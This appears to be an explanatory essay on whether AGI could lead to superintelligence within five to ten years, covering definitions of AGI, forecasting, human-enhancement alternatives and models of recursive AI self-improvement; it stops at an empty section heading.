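# Artificial general intelligence as a route to greater-than-human intelligence, and the claim that it is five to ten years away

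## What does it mean to reach greater-than-human intelligence through AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that performs about as well as humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain. Many researchers, investors and company leaders expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, and many of them expect the decisive breakthroughs within five to ten years. Counting from December 2026, that is between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036.

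In this scenario, engineers build a system about as able as a person. Because the system is software, they can copy it, run it on faster computers and improve its design, which nobody can do with a human expert. In time the copies, singly or together, outdo any human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, says that human-level AI has gone within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

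### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted by the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity*, 2010). People often leave out the end of that sentence, a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (quoted in an extract from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Bookmate). Good also expected the first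 such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a prediction that has held up well.

Good began with a machine already far beyond everyone. Chalmers rebuilt the argument with a lower first rung, so that it runs through AGI. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then goes:

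1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of will and deliberate prevention. The time terms are deliberately loose: "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Evidence for a date in the 2030s therefore has to come from elsewhere.

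Chalmers argues that AI is possible because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. He adds that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. Critics such as John Searle object that a system might reproduce human behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

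The step from human-level AI to greater-than-human AI (AI+) depends on how developers reach the human level. If they do it with a learning algorithm, they can improve the algorithm and train for longer. Biological reproduction, the only proven way of making human-level minds so far, offers no comparable way to go further. Anyone who rejects this step must hold that human ability is already at the limit, either of intelligence itself or of what people can create. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible.

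The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Good's reasoning and is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could be false. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, which is too small to count as an intelligence explosion. Very intelligent systems could also turn out to be not much better at designing other systems.

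Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only that gains in some ability, perhaps programming, help produce further gains in that ability, and that other abilities people care about improve along with it. The process could then start, at least in principle, from a system well below the human level overall.

### Four definitions of AGI

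Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues guess in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. Four examples show how much these definitions can differ.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because money provides a rough measure. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it. Law or custom might keep a machine from doing a job it is able to do. A simpler objection is that many narrow products also make a lot of money. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the iPhone as an example.

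Morris and colleagues instead propose a grid. One axis is performance, with five levels above "no AI": "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The other axis is generality, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid rates systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them. "Competent AGI" corresponds to most older ideas of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "virtuoso AGI". The grid's weakness is that it has only two levels of generality, narrow and general.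 *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of breadth.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It gives equal weight to ten of the theory's broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The project page lists no later model, so the scores can't be used to judge the systems of late 2026.

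Hendrycks and colleagues admit that simply adding up the ten scores has a defect, since a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory, a condition they call "amnesia". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same theory but treats general intelligence as adequacy across all the domains at once, and computes the total under a range of averaging rules. The choice of rule matters a great deal because with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, a single zero makes the whole score zero.

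High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone used in the large surveys of AI researchers, arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because it requires every task, it is by far the most demanding of the four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, a policy research organisation, points out that small changes in wording also matter. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

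Imagine a system that writes software better than 99% of professional programmers, and drafts contracts, keeps accounts and does market research better than the people who do that work professionally. It works for hours without supervision, but it learns nothing on the job, so a client has to repeat on Tuesday whatever they explained on Monday. Suppose also that the tasks it does better than people make up 60% of paid work by value.

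This system is AGI by OpenAI's charter, since 60% is "most". On DeepMind's grid it is a virtuoso at coding but falls short of competent AGI, because a general system must be able to learn new skills. It would score at most 90% on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is not HLMI, because it cannot do tasks that require getting to know a customer over a year. One company could therefore announce AGI and a rival could deny it, even if both agreed on what the machine can do.

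Even the pass under the charter is doubtful. Developers can make up for missing memory by feeding a system long records of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails to scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, the 60% is probably too high, because so much paid work needs that much context.

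Current AI systems have a milder version of the profile in the example. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, rates them as expert at coding tasks of several hours and superhuman at recalling information, and notes that even the 2025 update of DeepMind's paper puts AI at "emerging" AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fail the psychometric definition because it requires parity across the full range of abilities. Better tests may reduce disagreement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind levels, proposes a taxonomy of human cognition to test AI against, arguing that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

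Whether a system counts as AGI may matter less to Good's argument than how well it can program. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and they allow that strategically important kinds of AI may come before or after AGI. The imagined coder might be closer to Recursive AI than to a score of 100% on their definition of AGI.

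### Superintelligence and the Legg-Hutter measure

Definitions of superintelligence agree that it must be broad. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beats every human player but does not qualify, because it does nothing else. The definitions disagree on how capable a superintelligence must be. In the grid of Morris and colleagues, it outperforms every individual human. Genewein and colleagues require far more, a system that beats large groups of experts on virtually everything. They picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010; a superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. In their terms, a machine that merely equalled a good expert in every field would lie between AGI and superintelligence. Two people could therefore agree on what will exist in 2036 and still disagree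 on whether to call it superintelligent.

Calling an AGI more intelligent than humans raises the question of whether "more intelligent" means anything for minds very unlike ours. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the best-known formal answer. It considers an agent, human or machine, that acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. A task is any set of rules that turns actions into observations and rewards, as long as a computer program could reproduce the rules. Chess and a simulated shop are both tasks. The Legg-Hutter score is the agent's average reward over all such tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. A task's simplicity depends on the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a task that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

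Nobody can compute this score, because there are infinitely many tasks and the weights can't be computed either. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for its task, one would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the answer but never certify it. Any practical test therefore has to use an approximation.

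*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis, as a reason for giving simple tasks more weight. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, concede that one may doubt whether average performance over all computable worlds is the right measure of usefulness in this one. They do not take the score literally, but use it to treat intelligence as a continuum, with AGI at one point, superintelligence well above it, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that no other agent can outscore, at the top. AIXI is also incomputable, so although theory allows for intelligence far above the human level, how much of it can be achieved remains open.

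### What "AGI breakthroughs within five to ten years" can mean

The phrase is ambiguous, which helps whoever uses it. A speaker may mean a research advance that removes a known obstacle, such as AI models' lack of a dependable way to learn on the job or their tendency to make things up, known as hallucination. Hendrycks and colleagues count both among the barriers to AGI. But such an advance could come in 2032 and still leave AGI ten years away if other obstacles remained.

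A bolder version of the claim is that the first system to meet a definition of AGI will arrive in five to ten years. This can be tested only once the speaker names the definition, since the imagined coder would count as AGI in 2032 under OpenAI's charter but not under HLMI. The boldest version is that superintelligence will arrive in that window. That would require everything AGI requires, plus the further steps in Chalmers's argument, completed in a few years rather than decades.

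Anyone who expects superintelligence to come through AGI cannot consistently consider it more likely than AGI by the same date. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and superintelligence a 40% chance of following by then if AGI does arrive, the overall chance of superintelligence by that date is 40% of 50%, or 20%. Evidence that memory research is going well is directly relevant to the most modest claim, partly relevant to AGI, and barely relevant to superintelligence.

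### How to read a forecast

A careful timeline gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, 40% by the end of 2036, 50% by the end of 2041 and 80% by 2100. The median forecast is 2041, the year the probability reaches 50%. A newspaper would report this as "AGI in 2041", which omits the forecaster's 20% chance that AGI arrives inside the five-to-ten-year window, 20% chance that it comes sooner and 20% chance that it does not come this century. The median is also not the most likely year, since in this example each year up to 2036 has, on average, about twice the chance of each of the five years after it.

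Many forecasts give only one or two points on the probability curve. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put the probability of it arriving before 2100 at over one-half. Good, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth, thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which puts his median no later than 2000. The century ended without one, but this counts only somewhat against him, because he was allowing a substantial chance that it wouldn't happen. Judging a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which Sarma and colleagues note the field lacks.

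A group's "median" forecast is usually the middle answer, so half of the respondents named that date or a later one. It doesn't show how widely they disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and that the framing of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition is the same. In some surveys, respondents also give a date on the assumption that the milestone will arrive, so the median doesn't reflect any doubts that it will.

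Genewein and colleagues warn that the median may not be very informative for decisions. If AI progress accelerates further AI progress, small differences in the assumed growth rate produce enormous differences in the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues would rather treat forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, preparing for them without first agreeing on the odds. For a government that plans this way, the forecaster's 20% chance by the end of 2031 matters more than the headline date of 2041.

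## Why might AGI come before other ways of raising intelligence?

AGI is one of several ways intelligence could rise above today's highest level. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considered genetic enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, whole brain emulation (running a detailed software copy of a particular brain) and better-organised groups of people. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of that part of the book, Bostrom thought that biological enhancement and emulation would probably succeed after enough incremental progress, while the path to AI was less clear and might be discontinuous.

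Twelve years later AI is well ahead, mainly because its developers can learn from their mistakes faster. They can train a model, test it and start on a better one within months. People working on the other routes have to wait for children to grow up, for microscopes to scan a brain or for institutions to change.

### Genetic selection and editing

Genetic selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. It then adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as IQ. The parents then use the embryo with the highest score.

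*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculates how much embryo selection could raise IQ. It assumes that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.5 points, half the figure for the whole population. On a bell curve, the better of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the better of two embryos gives an average gain of 4.2 points. The best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, likens to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. The best of 100 is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 18.8 points, so going from ten embryos to 100 adds only about 7 points.

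Real predictors are much weaker than this calculation assumes. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, uses comparisons between siblings to estimate that even an ideal score of the usual kind would explain only 14% of the variation in IQ. A score published in 2022 explained 4.9%. Siblings have only half the genetic variance of the population, so the spread to put into the formula is 15 points times the square root of half the share of variation explained, or about 4.0 points for the ideal score and 2.3 for the 2022 score.

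| Average gain in IQ points | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread assumed by Shulman and Bostrom | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Ideal score (14%) | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 2022 score (4.9%) | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

For comparison, a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, gives a higher maximum gain of 9 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. But it relies on genetic estimates from the general population, and differences in family background can inflate those estimates.

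Ten healthy embryos is also an optimistic number, since a typical IVF cycle yields about five, and the best one may fail to implant. Using the best polygenic score available in 2016, the same cost-benefit analysis found that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points before accounting for such losses. The gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points when the analysis used the egg counts, failed implantations and miscarriages of two groups of real patients. *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*, which advocates the practice, gives a higher estimate of 3 to 8 points. Even that is modest, since average test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century.

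Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, reports that clinics already sell tests for embryos deemed "intelligent", although substantial clinical uncertainty remains. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer risk scores, advises against routine use of such screening on its own, partly because researchers have not fully tested the scores in embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* forecast in 2016 that the genes needed for accurate IQ prediction would be known within five to ten years, but ten years later the predictions are still imprecise.

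Even with better predictors, the longest delay would be waiting for the children to grow up. A child selected at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and could hardly begin research before the late 2040s, more than ten years after the five-to-ten-year window closes. Selection would also do little to raise the highest level of intelligence. Even a gain of 11.5 points would bring the average child of average parents only to an IQ of about 111, well within the ordinary range. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects.

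Iterated embryo selection could raise intelligence far more. Researchers would turn stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos into eggs and sperm, cross them, select again and repeat, completing several generations of breeding in a laboratory before any child was born. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, but the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the method more than ten years away, at a cost of perhaps $1 million to $100 million. If it worked in 2036, the first children would be old enough to do research in the late 2050s.

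Editing an embryo's DNA directly requires only one embryo, as *Embryo Editing* points out, but it demands more knowledge than selecting among embryos. Selection works as long as the variants in a polygenic score correlate with the trait, while editing requires finding the variants that cause it. Each edit adds little and may damage DNA elsewhere, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* finds that current methods do not scale beyond a few edits. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, by an advocate, lists techniques that might plausibly become feasible within two decades, after which the children would need another two decades to grow up.

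### Brain-computer interfaces

Adults could use brain implants, so there would be no need to wait for a new generation. An implant might provide perfect recall or fast arithmetic, or connect one brain to another. Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence. Surgery carries serious health risks, and the eyes and ears already bring information into the brain very well. The brain's ability to process that information is probably a tighter limit than the connection. Each brain also represents concepts in its own way, so there is no common format for copying knowledge between brains. *SRG 4* lists only medical implants, which relieve Parkinson's disease, help paralyzed people communicate, and control robot arms.

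The outlook had changed little by 2026. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, TsviBT (2026), who wants the technology to succeed, thinks the brain-implant company Neuralink is growing well commercially, but knows of no path to vastly more connections and finds it unclear how more connections would make anyone much more intelligent. One conjecture is that artificial wiring might help because the brain evolved so much white matter, its own long-distance wiring. Editing genes in adult brains would also avoid the wait, but researchers still lack a good way to deliver the edits, and much of the development that the genes influence is over by adulthood.

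### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers would preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections, and a large computer would run the network using models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom (2014) argued in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that emulation needs very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. A good emulation would start out about as intelligent as the person it copied, and its owners could run it faster or make copies of it.

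By autumn 2025, the largest brains researchers had fully mapped were those of adult fruit flies, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Several teams have imaged the brains of larval zebrafish and are correcting the maps, but those brains are no larger than a fly's.

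The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map, of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Another fall of the same proportion would bring this to about $50 billion. Even that figure is probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate, and people still have to correct the software's tracing errors by hand. Mapping even a small mammal's brain can produce an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data.

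A map of the connections also doesn't show how strong each connection is or when each neuron fires, and an emulation needs both. Researchers have to record neurons firing in a living brain, and no method has yet captured every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer activity from structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Modellers also don't know which biological details they can safely leave out. Computing power is a smaller problem, because researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons.

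Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, by the same report's estimate. More people and money would speed up the work, but funding it in order to overtake AGI might also bring AGI forward. Bostrom thought that, before emulation worked, what researchers learned would probably contribute to AI that borrows principles from the brain.

### Better-organised groups of people

Groups already solve problems that no individual could. They get better at this when they communicate better, reward people for the right things, fix bureaucratic failures and find good ways to combine what their members know. Writing, printing and markets all helped, and Bostrom considered the internet a candidate for becoming superintelligent one day. This route has by far the longest record of success, but it has been slow because people have to invent new institutions and then persuade others to adopt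 them.

Human communication also limits the organisational route. An expert who has spent thirty years on a subject can pass on only what fits into speech and writing, and students have to rebuild the rest. Genewein and colleagues describe human culture as passing through "low bandwidth bottlenecks" for this reason. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one reader argued that a team of humans with better and better AI would have no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The reply seems right, and it suggests that the organisational route turns into the AI route if pursued far enough.

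### The advantages of digital intelligence

Biological brains cannot take advantage of more computing power in the way that software can. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve:

- **Speed.** Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and developers can speed up a model's reasoning with faster chips or by running more of it in parallel.
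- **Memory.** An AI's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Copying.** Operators can duplicate an AI exactly, including everything it has learned. They can also pause a copy, back it up and restore it later.
- **Shared learning.** Copies can pool records of their experience. If they are similar enough, they can even combine the numerical adjustments that each makes while learning.
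- **Independence from particular hardware.** An AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer, or run across several at once.

A company that needs a hundred more patent lawyers has to recruit them or wait years while they train, but it could copy one capable AI patent lawyer as many times as it needed once it had the computers to run the copies. It is less certain that AIs could learn from one another's experience. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's actions does not always contain enough information to learn how to make decisions.

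*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's estimate that computer components are ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Faster components don't necessarily make for faster thinking, because a computer may need vastly more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion. Brains may also have advantages, such as analogue computation, which could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence argues that because people can exchange so little information, they have to form deep, compact models of the world, which machines with fast connections might never need to develop. Training on human writing seems to give AI some of those abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

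Most of these advantages explain why AGI might surpass people once it existed, and an emulated brain would share nearly all of them. Copying and full access to the code also help explain why AGI might come first, because developers can change one part of a system, run the old and new versions side by side and discard the worse one the same day. Nobody could test changes to children this way. AI also attracts far more investment than the other routes. None of this shows that AGI is close, since it could come before every alternative and still not arrive until 2080.

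### The case for enhancing humans first

Some people think the fastest route should not be taken first. Good's argument required a docile machine, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee one. Bostrom wrote that perhaps the most attractive path was to improve human cognition first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, and to build superintelligent machines afterwards. He did not think enhanced humans could keep up with the machines, and he expected that they would bring machine superintelligence forward by making faster progress in computer science. On balance, he still thought it better for more competent people to oversee the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier.

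This approach has a little funding. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, opened a $2–4 million grant round for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". TsviBT, one of several people recommending grants to the fund, wants technology that would let people become geniuses if they chose, and has little interest in small gains. TsviBT favours genetic methods because they copy variants already associated with high ability, so nobody has to work out how the brain produces intelligence. They could also reduce disease. TsviBT is sceptical of brain emulation, mainly because of its dangers.

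A reader in the *SRG 4* discussion objected that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. TsviBT has written separate essays on how enhancement could reduce the risk from AGI and how it could increase it. Bostrom's version of the case for enhancement depends on it improving people's judgement at least as much as their programming, and IQ tests don't measure whether it does.

Timing is the harder problem for biological enhancement. If AGI arrives at the end of 2036, a child selected as an embryo at the end of 2026 will be nine years old. When a reader asked whether enhancement could arrive soon enough to matter, TsviBT replied that confidence in short AI timelines is unjustified and that a pause in AI development is important in any case. The plan needs either longer timelines or a pause.

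## How could human-level AI lead to superintelligence?

Good considered one mechanism, in which machines design better machines. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: giving AI more computing power and data, finding new kinds of algorithm, organising many AIs into groups, and using AI to improve AI. All four can happen at once, and progress on one can help with the others. For example, a company with faster chips could run more AIs, some of which could work on better algorithms.

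Current AI systems already beat people at many tasks, so when the first AGI reaches the human median on its weakest abilities, it will be far above the median on others.

### More computing power

AI has improved over the past decade mainly because developers trained larger models on more data with more computing power. As these inputs grew, performance tended to follow smooth curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Of the four pathways, only scaling has enough history to fit a forecasting model to.

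The usual measure of AI progress is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard to about a third each year, which is equivalent to tripling the hardware. Multiplying the three gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year, which they round down to 10.

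At ten times a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billion-fold in ten. Ten billion copies of an AI could then run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. But small changes in the factors have large effects over a decade. Growth of 11.25 times a year instead of 10 would give a 32-billion-fold increase. A newer estimate puts algorithmic progress at six times a year, which would double the annual growth. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5 times a year, or about 3.4 million times in ten years. Genewein and colleagues use a slightly lower figure, four times a year, to illustrate the effect on prices. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

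It is much less clear how intelligence responds to effective compute. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially too. If each tenfold increase adds only a fixed amount of capability, a decade of growth at the estimated rate adds ten times that amount. Chess gives some reason for caution, because a program that tries every possible sequence of moves runs out of computing power long before it plays well. Strong chess programs need a good method for choosing which moves to ignore, and more computing power helps them only because somebody first found such a method.

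One argument for scaling avoids this problem. Suppose individual AIs never get beyond the human level, but companies can run millions or billions of them at many times human speed. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this wouldn't be a step beyond AGI. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of money, chips and energy can keep growing for long enough, and whether that many AIs can work together.

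### New kinds of algorithm

Most leading AI systems are built around the transformer, a type of neural network. Developers train the network to predict human-written text, refine it with further training, and then freeze it, so it learns nothing lasting from its work. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this approach is not enough even for AGI. Many researchers are trying to extend it with larger memories, learning on the job and better internal models of the world. Newer designs such as Mamba, for instance, need less computation to process long documents. A standard transformer compares every word with every other word, so a document twice as long takes about four times as much of this work, while in Mamba the work only doubles.

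A paradigm shift would be a more drastic change, such as chips that imitate neurons or systems that learn by trial and error from the start. It might make AI far more efficient or remove a limit that scaling could not overcome. Nobody can extrapolate a trend in such discoveries, so this pathway gives no basis for predicting a particular date.

It is also uncertain whether superintelligence requires a shift away from current methods. Training one large model to predict a huge variety of data can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI, the theoretical agent that no other agent can outscore. On this view, no known barrier prevents current methods from reaching superintelligence in principle, although Genewein and colleagues call the arguments incomplete.

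Alexander Lerchner has proposed a barrier to superintelligence. He argues that AI trained on human writing inherits human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. A modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would have no calculus and no concept of universal gravitation. Recent AI systems have proved new theorems, but mostly by exploring ideas that people had already defined. If Lerchner is right, individual AIs might stay near the human level in science while being much faster and having better memories. That would still leave a great deal of room for groups of them to surpass human abilities.

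### Large groups of AIs

A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and a group of AGIs might do the same on a much larger scale. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large such a group could be. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. Dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

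The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic. Even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the number of AIs could grow by a factor of about 25 a year, because the hardware available for running AI grows by a factor of 2.5 and the amount of AI each unit of hardware can run grows by a factor of about ten. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If these trends lasted until AIs did as much research as people, total research effort would then start to grow at close to the AI rate.

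AIs may be easier to organise than people. Human companies need layers of managers because a chief executive can't talk to 50,000 employees, but an AI chief executive more or less could. Companies could also let AI workers trade with one another in a market.

But a large group isn't automatically an intelligent one. Human organisations benefit from people's different skills and experience as well as from their working in parallel. Twenty million copies of one model can work in parallel, but they may all have the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of AIs often save time by splitting up work, but that their specialisation tends to be superficial. Some work can't be split up. If each step of a proof depends on the previous one, extra workers won't help much. Chan and colleagues also point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace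 one genius.

### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement could be the fastest pathway. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms by analogy with human history. First, AI can improve the code and designs of its successors, as genetic evolution improved the brain. Second, it can produce data and tools that later systems learn from, as people learn from books. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, became superhuman this way, by learning from games it played against itself. Third, AIs can specialise, which frees resources to support more AIs.

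Most models of the process cover only software. A company can use better software immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues therefore ask whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion if the amount of hardware stayed roughly constant.

Their model comes from the economics of innovation. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given computer can do, and let R be research effort. Then:

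growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage increase per year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once S has doubled.

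As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling S lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S in the equation gives:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

The pace of progress depends on how λ compares with β, which researchers usually express as the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the additional AI researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty, and each doubling of S takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, S grows exponentially, with each doubling taking the same time. If r is below 1, S keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer.

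Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the second takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 40 months, and the tenth takes 16 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so ten take 30 years and the tenth takes six and a half years.

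The starting speed also matters. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months.

| r | Ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings, if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 10 years | 45 months |
| 0.7 | 30 years | 11 years |

These figures measure efficiency, not intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the process in such models a "labour explosion" because it produces more AI workers, not necessarily smarter ones. He thinks this may make the models a lower limit, because AIs could also use their research to become more intelligent whenever that was the better choice. But the models' focus on efficiency means that nobody has yet properly modelled the intelligence explosion that Good described.

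### Estimates of r

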